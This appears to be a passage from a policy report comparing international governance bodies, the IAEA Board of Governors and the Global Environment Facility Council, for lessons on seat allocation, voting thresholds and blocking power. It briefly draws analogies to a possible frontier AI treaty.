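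The number of acceptances the amendment needs rises as states join the Agency. In August 2007 it needed 96 and, according to the dates in the IAEA list, had 47, which left it 49 short. By July 2025 another 21 states had accepted, but the number needed had risen by 24, so the amendment was 52 short.

With about 180 members, 61 can keep the amendment out of force by not accepting it, even if they don't oppose it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Iran have not accepted it, and neither have many states that might benefit from it. Of the five states that started the campaign in 1977, only Libya and Pakistan have accepted it, and only ten African states have done so in total. Mayhew suggests fatigue or indifference as the reason, and reports that some now consider the amendment out of date. A frontier AI treaty that fixed the number of board seats and allowed changes only on similar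 terms could face the same problem as its membership grew.

The second condition is that the Board adopts, and the General Conference confirms, a list that assigns every member state to one of the eight areas. Each body must approve the list by 90 per cent of those voting. Four governors could defeat it if all 35 voted, and 16 states could defeat it at the Conference if 150 voted.

Agreeing on the list is difficult mainly because of Israel. In 1995 Israel proposed a list that put it in the Middle East and South Asia, but Arab states refused to accept it there before a comprehensive peace. The original Japanese text required only a two-thirds vote to approve the list. Slovenia proposed the higher threshold in 1999, along with a rule that any later change would need consensus within the areas affected. Mayhew considers these changes essentially the protection the Arab states had asked for.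 The changes helped to get the amendment approved but made it much harder to bring into force. No list has been adopted. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft existed, some said the subject was too sensitive and others said there were several drafts.

### States without an area

Without a list, some states also have no route to the Board. Elected seats are allotted to areas, and in practice each area's group decides which of its members serves next. No group has to accept a new member, and the IAEA's secretariat does not assign states to groups. A state that no group will admit cannot be elected, however long it has belonged to the Agency.

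The IAEA's *Composition of Regional Groups* (1996) explains why this is hard to reconcile with the Statute. Article VI assumes that every member belongs to an area, and Article IV bases the Agency on the sovereign equality of its members. But neither the Statute nor any later decision defines the areas' boundaries. Greece and Turkey have both held Western European seats, although they lie east of several countries in the Eastern European area.

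The Director General concluded in the report that a group's members should have a say in who belongs to it but not the final word. There was a precedent in 1961, when Viet Nam won a Far East seat over the objections of China and the Philippines, although the area then had only four acknowledged members. So the plenary can overrule a group, but in recent decades it has generally left the decision to the groups.

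In 2023 Kazakhstan circulated a list of 17 "arealess" states. The General Conference voted 99 to two, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the groups to be flexible. Supporters of the arealess states also suggested that a group that left an application unanswered should give one of its nominations for an elected seat to an arealess state, but the idea made no progress.

Kazakhstan had been trying to join a group for some 30 years. By 2025 it had written support from China, Japan, Mongolia and Vietnam for joining the Far East group, according to a communication that the IAEA circulated. South Korea also supported the move, on condition that its own position on the Board did not suffer. Its concern is understandable because the Far East has only one guaranteed elected seat. If China and Japan keep designated seats, admitting Kazakhstan means that six states share the elected seat instead of five.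 With two-year terms, each would get a turn every 12 years instead of every ten, unless it won a floating seat.

Just before the General Conference of September 2025, Kazakhstan announced that it would stand for the Far East seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was. A contested election threatened to disrupt the meeting. After negotiations on the floor, the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan if no member objected before the Board met in November. The IAEA (2025) announced that the Philippines was among the states elected that week.

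On 21 November, Kazakhstan became the group's eighth member, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025). Earlier support from group members must have helped, but the threat to stand brought a decision within weeks. Kyrgyzstan appears not to have been admitted. The Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan’s Efforts* lists the states that have joined groups since 2023 as Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Nepal, and reports that 12 remain outside.

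Membership of a group puts Kazakhstan in line for a seat but does not guarantee one. It was not among the 11 states elected on 17 September 2026, which are listed in Yicai's Chinese news report *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026). The Philippines' term runs until 2027. Most of the remaining 12 states have not accepted the 1999 amendment, although its list would place all of them in an area.

### A Board that designates its successors

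States with advanced nuclear technology hardly have to wait for a seat, because the outgoing Board makes its designations every year and can choose the same state any number of times. Iran has complained since 2015 about these states' "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". It argues that this places the more representative General Conference below a body on which most members can never sit.

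The early Boards support the charge that some members were nearly permanent. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States all had designated seats in 1957, 1963 and 1973. An American delegate acknowledged in 1969 that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members".

"Self-perpetuating" is less exact, because elected members also take part in the designations and have outnumbered designated members since 1973. If everyone voted, 18 of today's 22 elected members would be enough to refuse to designate a state again. But they would have to agree on which state was more advanced, and the Agency has never settled how to measure advancement. Chile complained in 1994 that the criteria were vague and lacked transparency. The Board has traditionally announced its choices in alphabetical order, without stating whether it chose a state as one of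 the ten most advanced in the world or as the most advanced in its area.

In the late 1990s an expert group drew up a long list of possible measures, including reactors, fuel production, research budgets and patents. Its members could not agree on how to weight them, or on whether to count a state's non-proliferation record and its payments to the Agency. In 1982 Spain had proposed a simpler test, which was to designate the states with the most nuclear generating capacity, as verified by the Agency. That would have left the Board much less discretion, but developing countries largely ignored the proposal and kept pressing for more elected seats.

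The main argument for designated seats is that the Agency needs the most advanced states to take part all the time. In 1969 India argued for combining geographical representation with these states' direct and continuous participation. The arrangement it was defending gave it a seat by then, but that does not make the argument wrong. States with large nuclear industries bring experience that a new member might take most of a two-year term to acquire. The Agency also depends on their cooperation, and they might cooperate less if they were regularly off the Board.

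The Philippines rejected the principle altogether in 1988, arguing that a body open to all states could not justify different classes of membership. A narrower criticism seems harder to answer. Continuous participation may be a good reason to guarantee seats to advanced states, but it does not justify leaving the criteria vague or letting the sitting Board apply them.

In reply to Iran's criticism, Britain defended the Board as the Agency's "highest policy-making body", and the United States said the 1999 amendment was the appropriate way to change the Board's composition. Neither Iran nor the United States had accepted that amendment by the spring of 2026.

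## The IAEA Board of Governors: what elected members have blocked, delayed and lost

No governor has a veto, and most Board decisions need only a simple majority of the votes cast. The IAEA's rules of procedure require a two-thirds majority to set the size of the budget, appoint the Director General, reopen a recent decision or change the rules. The Board can add subjects to this list by a simple majority. Members that expect to lose future votes would benefit from a longer list, but they need a majority to extend it.

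The IAEA Statute divides decisions between the Board and the General Conference.

| Decision | Board | General Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| Appointing the Director General | Two-thirds | Approves by simple majority |
| Admitting a new member | Recommends by simple majority | Approves by simple majority |
| Suspending a member for persistent violations | Recommends by simple majority | Two-thirds |
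| Amending the Statute | Comments only | Two-thirds, then acceptance by two-thirds of all members |
| Approving Agency projects | Simple majority | No vote needed |
| Finding a state in non-compliance and reporting it to the Security Council | Simple majority | No vote needed |

The last row covers reports of non-compliance to the UN, the most serious step the Agency can take against a state. The Conference must approve most of the Agency's reports to the UN, but the Statute exempts these, so the roughly 145 member states without a Board seat have no vote on them.

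Fifteen of the 22 elected seats go to areas outside Europe. If those 15 members voted together, they would have more than enough votes to block a budget. To defeat a proposal that needs only a simple majority, they would need three allies if everyone voted, such as Brazil, India and South Africa, which have often held designated seats.

### Safeguards money and technical cooperation

These numbers favour developing states most in budget decisions. Those states have used this position to bargain over spending on safeguards and technical cooperation. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Technical cooperation helps states use nuclear technology in areas such as medicine, farming and power generation.

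The Statute funds safeguards from the regular budget, to which all members must contribute on a fixed scale. Technical cooperation depends mainly on voluntary contributions. Rich states have generally been keener on safeguards, while many developing states joined the Agency largely for technical assistance and have therefore resisted increases in safeguards spending unless technical cooperation also grew.

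In 2003 the Board agreed to the first large real increase in the regular budget for many years, much of it for safeguards. The package also raised the target for voluntary contributions to technical cooperation. Developing states had enough votes to block the budget in both the Board and the General Conference, where 51 votes could have blocked it with 150 states voting.

The veto won the developing states a concession, but a weaker one than they gave in return. A state can eventually lose its vote for failing to pay its share of the regular budget, but not for missing a voluntary target. The developing states' main protection is that the Agency regularly needs a new budget, so they can raise the matter again.

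Blocking the whole budget would also be a crude way to use this power, because the regular budget pays the Agency's staff, including those who run technical cooperation. The Statute requires the Board to submit new estimates if the Conference rejects the first ones, but it has no rule for what happens if the two bodies never agree.

### Fuel reserves and the right to enrich, 2006 to 2010

The dispute over fuel reserves was about enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope used in reactors and bombs. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons material. Several governments and private groups therefore proposed reserves of low-enriched uranium, which works in reactors but not in weapons. A country that could rely on a reserve in an emergency would have less reason to build its own plant.

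According to Seed Daily, many developing countries suspected that the proposals were a way for Western nuclear powers to limit other countries' right to develop peaceful nuclear technology.

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, proposed a reserve run by the IAEA. The investor Warren Buffett would give $50 million if member states provided another $100 million. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves NTI-supported fuel bank* (2010) lists contributions from the United States, the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Norway, which add up to about $107 million. The contributions from Kuwait and the Emirates show that not all developing countries opposed the idea.

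Harvey's *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* describes Russia's September 2007 proposal for a separate reserve of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk, in Siberia. A country whose supply had failed for reasons that were neither technical nor commercial could apply to the IAEA, and the Director General would assess whether it qualified.

The plans stalled at the Board in June 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. Before the Board tried again that November, the US State Department sent a cable, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, telling embassies as far apart as those in New Zealand and Cameroon to seek support for the Russian plan.

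On 27 November 2009 the Board approved the Angarsk reserve by 23 votes to eight, with three abstentions and one member absent. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Aim for Fuel Bank Endorsement* names the eight opponents as Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela. India and Kenya were among those that abstained.

Even if the abstainers and the absent member had joined the opponents, they would have lost by 23 to 12. Those 12 could still have stopped the meeting by staying away, since the 23 supporters were one short of a quorum. But the abstainers had not opposed the plan, and the supporters could have called another meeting.

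The resolution described the reserve as a "back-up solution only" and said that it must not disturb the existing fuel market. These limits probably reassured commercial suppliers more than states that wanted to enrich uranium themselves.

The NTI plan took another year. NTI had set a deadline for the IAEA to meet its conditions and repeatedly extended it. Corey Hinderstein, an NTI vice president, said in October 2010 that NTI considered the plan's prospects before each extension and, if they seemed unlikely to improve, would have to ask, "What are we waiting for?"

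The Board approved the plan on 3 December 2010 with 28 votes in favour and none against. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan stayed away. Eight members had voted no the previous year. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* attributes the change partly to some strong opponents having rotated off the Board. These presumably included Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia, which had voted no in 2009 but were not among the abstainers in 2010.

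The text had also answered the main objection. Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank* quotes a restricted Board document under which member states' rights, including the right to build or expand their own fuel production, "shall remain intact". The wording gave developing states no new right, but it made it harder to argue later that the fuel bank had made national enrichment unnecessary.

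The opponents therefore won a delay and a written assurance, although they never had the votes to block the reserve. It is hard to say how much of the four-year gap between NTI's offer and its approval was due to them, because raising the matching money also took time. Their leverage came from the sponsors' wish for broad support, since a reserve meant to make countries feel secure would have been less convincing if many of its potential users had opposed it.

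The dispute also was not simply between elected and designated members. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had advanced nuclear industries, so they had more to lose from limits on enrichment than most elected members did. States that only hoped to buy fuel had less reason to object.

### Iran, 2005 and 2006

The Board was less patient over Iran. For decades it had normally adopted resolutions by consensus. Rediff reported in 2005 that the Board had voted only twice in the previous 20 years, in 1993 and 2003, both times on sending North Korea's case to the Security Council.

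On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. According to Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005), Venezuela voted no. The abstainers were Algeria, Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa, Sri Lanka, Tunisia, Vietnam and Yemen.

Before the vote, Russia had tried to remove from the draft what DW describes as an automatic requirement to refer Iran to the Security Council, but the European sponsors refused. However, the resolution left the timing of a referral open. Diplomats told RFE/RL (2005) that it would not come before November, after the Director General's next report.

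India voted yes, although its *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005) calls the finding "not justified", because the same draft acknowledged Iran's good progress in correcting its breaches. India nevertheless said the draft had dealt with two major concerns. Observers quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat* thought the vote reflected India's new relationship with the United States. Both explanations could be true, and the published statement does not show how much pressure India was under.

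The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, a little over four months after the finding. This time the vote was 27 to three, with five abstentions. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted no, and Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya and South Africa abstained, according to Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006).

Support grew between the two votes because Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen, which had all abstained in September, voted yes the second time. Ten of the Board's members had also changed, but this did not add to the yes votes, because five of the departing members had voted yes in September and five of the ten new members did so in the second vote. The states that disliked an immediate referral had got a delay, but the sponsors used it to win over five of them.

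Russia's and China's support also mattered in the Security Council, where both have vetoes. The Council later demanded that Iran halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

### Iran, 2024 to 2026

An investigation into uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites led to a new series of votes. The table compares these votes with the earlier pair. Its last column assumes that every abstainer had voted no, and shows how many supporters would also have had to vote no for the resolution to fail.

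| Date | Decision | For, against, abstained | Voted no | Supporters who would have had to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 22, 1, 12 | Venezuela | 5 |
| 4 February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27, 3, 5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela | 10 |
| 5 June 2024 | Censure | 20, 2, 12 | China, Russia | 3 |
| 21 November 2024 | Censure | 19, 3, 12 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia | 2 |
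| 12 June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 19, 3, 11 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia | 3 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demand for information and access | 21, 3, 10 | China, Niger, Russia | 4 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23, 3, 8 | China, Niger, Russia | 6 |

Each of these resolutions would have passed even if every abstainer had voted no, unlike the Syria resolution of 2011. But the margin was narrow in November 2024. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024) records 19 votes in favour. If two of those 19 and all 12 abstainers had voted no, the resolution would have failed in a tie. The June censure had passed with one more yes vote, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024).

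Iran had no seat and tried to persuade states that did. The day before the November vote, its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called his counterparts in Algeria, Bangladesh, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Pakistan and South Africa and urged them to block the resolution. Iran International's *Iran threatens 'decisive' response against nuclear censure at IAEA* (2024) also reports that Iran threatened to retaliate if the resolution passed. Of the six, only Burkina Faso voted no. Most governments that abstained apparently did so to avoid taking sides between Iran and the Western powers, even though abstaining did nothing to stop the resolution.

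The finding of June 2025 also passed with 19 votes. Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador and Morocco among the supporters. If three of these four and all the abstainers had voted against the resolution, it would have failed. Developing states lacked a blocking minority as much because they were divided as because they held too few seats.

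Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran then refused to let inspectors into the damaged sites. In June 2026 the Board called information and access "essential and urgent". The standard safeguards agreement allows the Board to demand action without delay once it has decided that the action is essential and urgent. According to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026), the resolution did not include a referral, but the Board said it stood ready to take further steps.

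The referral followed in September. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the step had been under consideration since the finding of June 2025. Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but in practice it chooses when. This time almost 15 months passed between the finding and the referral, compared with about four in 2005–06.

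Elected members probably did little to cause the longer delay. The sponsors had a majority in June 2025 and again in June 2026, and a senior Western diplomat described the June 2026 resolution as a way to keep up diplomatic pressure. War and negotiations gave the sponsors their own reasons to wait. The thin majority of 2025 may have made them more cautious, but the published accounts do not show this.

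Support grew between June and September 2026, when yes votes rose by two and abstentions fell by two. The Board had the same members for both votes, because new members take their seats only at the end of the General Conference, so on balance two governments moved from abstaining to supporting a stronger measure. Xinhua's *伊朗批评国际原子能机构理事会通过的伊核决议* (2026) describes all eight remaining abstainers as developing countries and names Brazil, Egypt, India, South Africa and Thailand. Brazil, Egypt and India had voted to report Iran in 2006.

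Iran complained that the Board had adopted the resolution "nonconsensually", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The complaint had no legal force because the rules do not require consensus. Dissent can still weaken a resolution politically, and Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the referral lacked a legal basis. But in the votes from 2024 to 2026, the abstaining members achieved little beyond recording their doubts.

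The majority also did not get what it wanted from Iran. In November 2026 the Director General told the Board that the only inspections of the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's president had said in September that the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The majority needed at most 18 votes to pass a resolution, but it could not have the resolution carried out unless Iran cooperated or states outside the Board's control applied pressure.

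### What governors learn about inspections

The Agency's staff run routine inspections without a Board vote on each one, whereas councils under some later treaties can vote to stop certain inspections. Governors mostly see the results. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board.

These reports can be detailed. The Agency told governments that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent before the attacks of June 2025. Governments also had longer to study the evidence than the 72 hours the rules guarantee. The Agency sent them its critical report on Iran on 31 May 2025, 12 days before the vote, according to Kyabram Free Press' *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations*.

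Governors do not, however, have a general right to see inspectors' files. The standard safeguards agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states, which the IAEA published in 1972, forbids the Agency to tell other states what it learns in a country. The Agency may share such information with the Board, but only what it needs to share to do its job. The rule protects commercial secrets, and few states would admit inspectors without it.

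The rule also leaves governors dependent on what the staff choose to include in a report. The United States and other major powers can check it against their own intelligence, but most elected members cannot. A government that doubts the evidence may then find it easier to abstain than to argue that the Agency is wrong.

Officially, the public learns less. The Board can release documents. In November 2009 it authorised publication of its resolutions on Iran and the Angarsk reserve and of the Director General's report on Iran, and IAEA (2009) announced the votes on both resolutions. But the details often come from leaks. The Acronym Institute described the votes of September 2005 as confidential and took its list of how members voted from leaked reports. In 2026 journalists still relied on anonymous diplomats for the vote counts.

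Secrecy makes it easier for a government to vote against a powerful ally or a neighbour without a public quarrel, though it offers little protection from the sponsors, who are in the room and can watch the show of hands. It also means that parliaments and citizens at home have trouble finding out what their governor did.

### The nuclear-weapon states' own programmes

In all these cases, the Board judged a state that had promised not to build nuclear weapons. It has much less authority over states that already have them. Under the IAEA Statute, safeguards apply to the Agency's own projects, to arrangements whose parties request them, and to a state's other nuclear activities at that state's request.

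The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. They have opened some civilian facilities to inspection under voluntary agreements, but they choose which ones and can exclude others for reasons of national security. The agreements do not cover their weapons programmes. An American governor can therefore vote on whether Iran has accounted for its uranium, while governors who support Iran cannot ask for the same accounting of American weapons material.

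Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, made a related complaint after the September 2026 vote, saying that certain countries had attacked safeguarded facilities, disrupted normal verification and then used the disruption as grounds for a resolution, Xinhua reported. The finding of non-compliance came before the attacks and concerned older, undeclared sites, so the attacks do not explain the whole case against Iran. But the referral placed obligations on Iran and none on the states that had bombed it.

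The Angarsk reserve was unusual because a nuclear-weapon state needed the Board's approval. The Director General could not sign the agreement unless the Board approved it, so inaction favoured the opponents. But the Board controlled only the part that Russia wanted to place under the Agency. Harvey points out that the separate International Uranium Enrichment Center at the same site did not require IAEA approval.

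More elected seats would not change this, because the Board can exercise only the powers in the Statute. It could pass a resolution asking the nuclear-weapon states to accept full inspections, but those states could decline. Member states could amend the Statute, but a state unwilling to accept the amendment could leave the Agency.

If an agency for frontier AI copied this arrangement, excluded states would vote mainly on whether one of them had secretly trained a forbidden system. They could delay budgets and argue over the terms of shared services, but the board would not review the permitted developers' training runs. Excluded states would have a say over those runs only if the founding treaty required the permitted states to submit them for inspection or approval.

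## The Global Environment Facility Council and its 32 constituencies, from 1994

At the IAEA every governor has one vote, and at the IMF votes depend largely on money. Voting at the Global Environment Facility (GEF) takes both states and money into account. The GEF gives grants and cheap loans to developing countries and countries in transition, to cover the extra cost of making a project benefit the global environment. Richer countries provide nearly all the funds, so they are the privileged members, and the recipients are the nearest equivalent of excluded states.

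### From World Bank votes to a new Instrument

France proposed the fund in 1989. It began in 1991 as a pilot programme of the World Bank, the UN Development Programme and the UN Environment Programme, with about $1 billion. The Bank administered it, and countries voted according to their shares of the Bank's capital. The *Summary report, 31 May* (2026) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks, attributes the later restructuring to developing countries' demands for democratic decision-making.

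Those countries probably had some leverage, because the new conventions on climate change and biodiversity needed a fund and both called for a restructured GEF. In March 1994 representatives of 73 countries met in Geneva and accepted the Instrument, the founding document of the new GEF. The Bank still hosts the GEF and holds its money as trustee, but no longer runs it.

The Instrument also protects donors. GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) reproduces the rule that constituencies must represent all participants fairly while "giving due weight to the funding efforts of all donors". The voting rule was a compromise that required both a majority of states and a majority by contributions. One vote per state would have let recipients decide how to spend other countries' money, while voting by contributions alone would have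 kept the kind of system that developing countries had rejected.

### How states share the seats

Recipient countries hold 18 of the Council's 32 seats. An annex to the Instrument assigns six of these to Africa, six to Asia and the Pacific, four to Latin America and the Caribbean, and two to countries in transition in central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. The other 14 seats belong mainly to donors.

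Recipient countries in each region form their own groups. An older copy of GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility*, which includes all the annexes, lists criteria they might use, such as shared environmental problems, vulnerability and contributions to the fund. Donors group themselves mainly by how much they have paid, so a large donor can have its own seat while smaller ones share. Australia, New Zealand and South Korea share one seat, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025).

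A constituency's alternate has full power to act when the member is absent. Both serve for three years unless the constituency decides otherwise, and representatives rotate between the two roles, according to *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)* by the GEF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO).

If the countries in a constituency cannot agree on a successor, the sitting member stays on, which favours the country already in the seat. The Council's rules of procedure, reprinted in GEF (2024), provide for a conflict resolution commissioner to help the group agree. The Council's own voting rules apply to the appointment unless the constituency chooses another method, so past contributions could count there too.

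A state can move to another constituency if the countries in it agree and the Council confirms the change. A state that cannot find a group can ask the GEF's chief executive to approach one. The group can still refuse, as regional groups can at the IAEA, but at least an official is responsible for looking for a place. In June 2025 the Council's agenda included welcoming two countries to the East Asia constituency.

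Members have sometimes been dissatisfied with the system. A governance paper that GEF IEO published for the GEF's fourth overall evaluation recommended dealing with the constituencies' problems to give members a greater sense of ownership. The Council revised its rules on appointments in 2024.

### Sixty per cent of states and 60 per cent of money

The Council must first try to reach consensus. If "all practicable efforts" have failed on a matter of substance, any member can require a formal vote. The proposal then needs both "a 60 percent majority of the total number of Participants" and "a 60 percent ...".

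The participants are all the states that belong to the GEF, not the 32 Council members. There were 186 in June 2026, so a proposal would need the support of 112. By the blocking formula, 186 − 112 + 1 = 75 states could defeat it. The required majority is based on the total number of participants, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

The division of seats therefore makes no difference in a formal vote. Each Council member casts the votes of the states in its constituency and can cast them separately, so a small country can have its vote counted as it wishes even if the rest of its constituency disagrees. This is not possible at the IMF.

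Each country's counted contributions include what it has actually paid since the pilot programme. A donor that stops paying keeps credit for its past contributions, although its share falls as others pay more, and a new donor starts with almost no credit.

The pledges for the first replenishment, the 1994 to 1997 funding round, illustrate the rule. Countries named in the Instrument pledged 1,394 million special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account. The United States pledged 22 per cent of this and Japan 21 per cent. The table combines those shares with the 186 participants of 2026 and assumes that the 1994 pledges were the only contributions ever made.

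| States voting yes | Number of states | Share of contributions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the United States and Japan | 184 | 57% | Fails on contributions |
| All except the 18 main donors | 168 | 3% | Fails on contributions |
| All except 75 recipients that paid nothing | 111 | 100% | Fails on number of states |
| The 18 main donors and 94 recipients that paid nothing | 112 | 97% | Passes |

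On these figures the United States could not block a proposal alone, although it can block some major decisions at the IMF. It would have needed Japan, or a pair such as Germany and France, which would have brought its side to about 42 per cent. Contributions from the pilot programme and later replenishments have changed the shares, so different combinations of donors may be able to block proposals today.

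Recipients have far more than the 75 states they need. One GEF programme alone supports plans for biodiversity finance in 91 countries. If recipient constituencies had eight countries each, ten constituencies voting together would be enough. But recipients could not pass a proposal alone, because the eight that pledged money in 1994 together provided about 2 per cent of the total.

The main donors also cannot pass a proposal alone, because there are too few of them. In Coleman's terms, each side has strong power to prevent action, but neither can initiate it without the other.

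### A formal vote that members avoid

The Council appears never to have held a formal vote. GEF IEO describes all the Council's decisions as made by consensus, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's accounts of recent meetings describe members adopting budgets, projects and policies without a vote. Neither source specifically rules out a vote in an earlier year.

One reason to avoid a vote is the delay. Members must receive the motion in writing, and the Council can vote only at its following meeting. Regular meetings normally take place in June and December, so the vote would usually come about six months later. The chief executive and the elected co-chair can call a special meeting sooner, with four weeks' notice. A vote would also put each state's position on the public record, which consensus allows governments to avoid.

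The possibility of a vote still affects bargaining. A member that objects alone can expect to lose a vote, so it has reason to settle for a small change or a note in the record. An objector with enough allies to block on either count can hold out for more. Both sides can roughly work out whether the objector has enough allies without calling a vote.

A dispute in 2020 suggests that one objection may not always block a proposal, even though GEF IEO defines consensus as no member objecting. China, both a recipient and a donor, objected to a project in Bhutan that was part of a work programme, the package of projects the Council approves together. According to Drive to Kerala (2020), a website relaying a report by Strat News Global, most members supported Bhutan and the Council adopted the package anyway. A footnote recorded China's objection but not its reasons. This account is second-hand,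 but it fits the rules, which let the chair determine whether there is a consensus.

Between meetings, the chief executive can send members a proposed decision, which passes if no one objects within a period of at least two weeks. A single objection has a more certain effect here than at a meeting, because it sends the decision to the next meeting. Decisions with financial implications also need replies from two-thirds of the members, or 22, so 11 members could delay one by not replying.

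Four members together can hold up a project by asking the Council to review it because they think it breaks the Instrument or GEF policy. The chief executive then cannot endorse the project until the Council finds that it complies, and a blocking minority on either count could prevent that finding. In December 2025 some members asked for second reviews of certain projects because of security and financial risks in the host countries. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–19 December 2025* (2025) does not indicate whether they used the four-member rule. The Council approved the package of 30 projects, and the GEF's staff agreed to do the reviews and add the footnotes members wanted. The concern about misuse of funds suggests that at least some of the requests came from donors.

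### What a veto is worth without new money

Donors and recipients have equal formal power to block each other, but recipients lose more when the two sides fail to agree. If the Council rejects a work programme, the money stays in the trust fund and recipients wait for their projects. A recipient with a project in the programme therefore has a strong reason to accept the rest of it. The GEF's staff decide what goes into the programme, which gives them some of the advantage that Romer and Rosenthal found officials have when they control the proposal.

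Donors also have protection outside the Council. Under the terms for 1994 to 1997, a country could pledge money that its legislature had not yet approved. If a donor that had pledged more than 20 per cent of the total fell behind in getting that approval, any other donor could tell the trustee to hold back later instalments of its own contribution. Only the United States and Japan had pledged that much. A delay in the US Congress could have held up other countries' money without a Council vote.

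Recipients also have some influence outside the Council, which must follow the priorities and eligibility rules set by all the parties, including recipients, to each convention that the GEF serves. But this gives them little control over how much donors pay. At the climate conference of November 2025, the least developed countries sought guidance to expand a fund that the GEF runs for them to at least $3 billion by 2030, but did not get it. A pledging session for the fund could not take place because too few donors supported it. In December, 11 of the fund's projects had passed technical review, but there was money for only four.

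### Two decisions of June 2026

The Council met in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, from 31 May to 3 June 2026. Two of its decisions show how much members could still change at that stage. One concerned the 18 organisations, such as the UN Development Programme, that pass GEF money to recipients. The Council had agreed in 2025 to consider adding up to three more, with a focus on the least developed countries and small island states.

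The draft procedure began with organisations that two climate funds had already approved. Several members objected that this might exclude organisations with expertise in other areas, such as chemicals or land. The Council suspended the discussion and adopted a revised text the next day. The new version referred to all five GEF subject areas and changed the minimum eligibility criteria.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name the members who objected, so recipients may not deserve all the credit. It is also unclear how much recipients gained. Some members had asked for a way to bring in national agencies, which might have let countries receive money through their own institutions. The GEF's staff replied that national bodies lacked the necessary geographical reach and scale.

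The other decision was about the System for Transparent Allocation of Resources (STAR), the formula that divides part of the GEF's money among recipient countries. The proposed version gave more weight to national income, which would favour poorer countries, and lowered the maximum any one country could receive. Several members warned that these changes might hurt countries that were becoming richer but remained vulnerable to environmental damage. One member pointed out that the formula would give about 43 per cent of the money to the least developed countries and small islands, although the agreed goal was 35 per cent.

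A GEF staff member replied that the proposal reflected the replenishment negotiations. The Council approved it, noting that the 43 per cent was preliminary and requesting a review halfway through the funding period. The members who had objected to the formula could reopen the question later, but they apparently won no change to it. Recipients were unlikely to unite against the formula, because the poorest countries stood to gain what others might lose.

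### Replenishment, before the Council votes

Donors negotiate their contributions every four years. These negotiations also produce a spending strategy, policy recommendations and a model for allocating the money, so they settle much of what the Council will later consider.

The Instrument lists the participants in the first replenishment as 18 donors that were not recipients and eight recipients that also gave money: Brazil, China, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, India, Mexico, Pakistan and Turkey. Seven of the eight pledged exactly 4 million special drawing rights. New Zealand and Portugal added to their smaller basic shares to reach the same figure, while Ireland, which pledged less, did not take part. This suggests that joining the talks required a minimum contribution, which most recipients did not make.

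The ninth replenishment (GEF-9) took 18 months to negotiate and covers July 2026 to June 2030. When the Council received the package in Samarkand, donors had initially pledged $3.9 billion, about 27 per cent less than the $5.33 billion of the previous round. Several members were disappointed, but rejecting the package could not have increased the money and might have delayed it. The Council endorsed the package on the first day of its meeting.

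Further pledges from Spain and Uzbekistan brought the total to about $4.4 billion, according to GEF's *UN Biodiversity Conference gets finance boost for action on nature*. GEF announced that pledges from Denmark and South Korea at the COP31 climate conference had raised it above $4.5 billion, still about 15 per cent below the previous round. Paul (2026) reported in *At GEF’s Eighth Assembly, Uzbekistan Signals New Role as Donor* that Uzbekistan had said in Samarkand that it would become a donor. Its payments will count towards the contributions majority, but a few new donors will not give recipients a blocking share of contributions.

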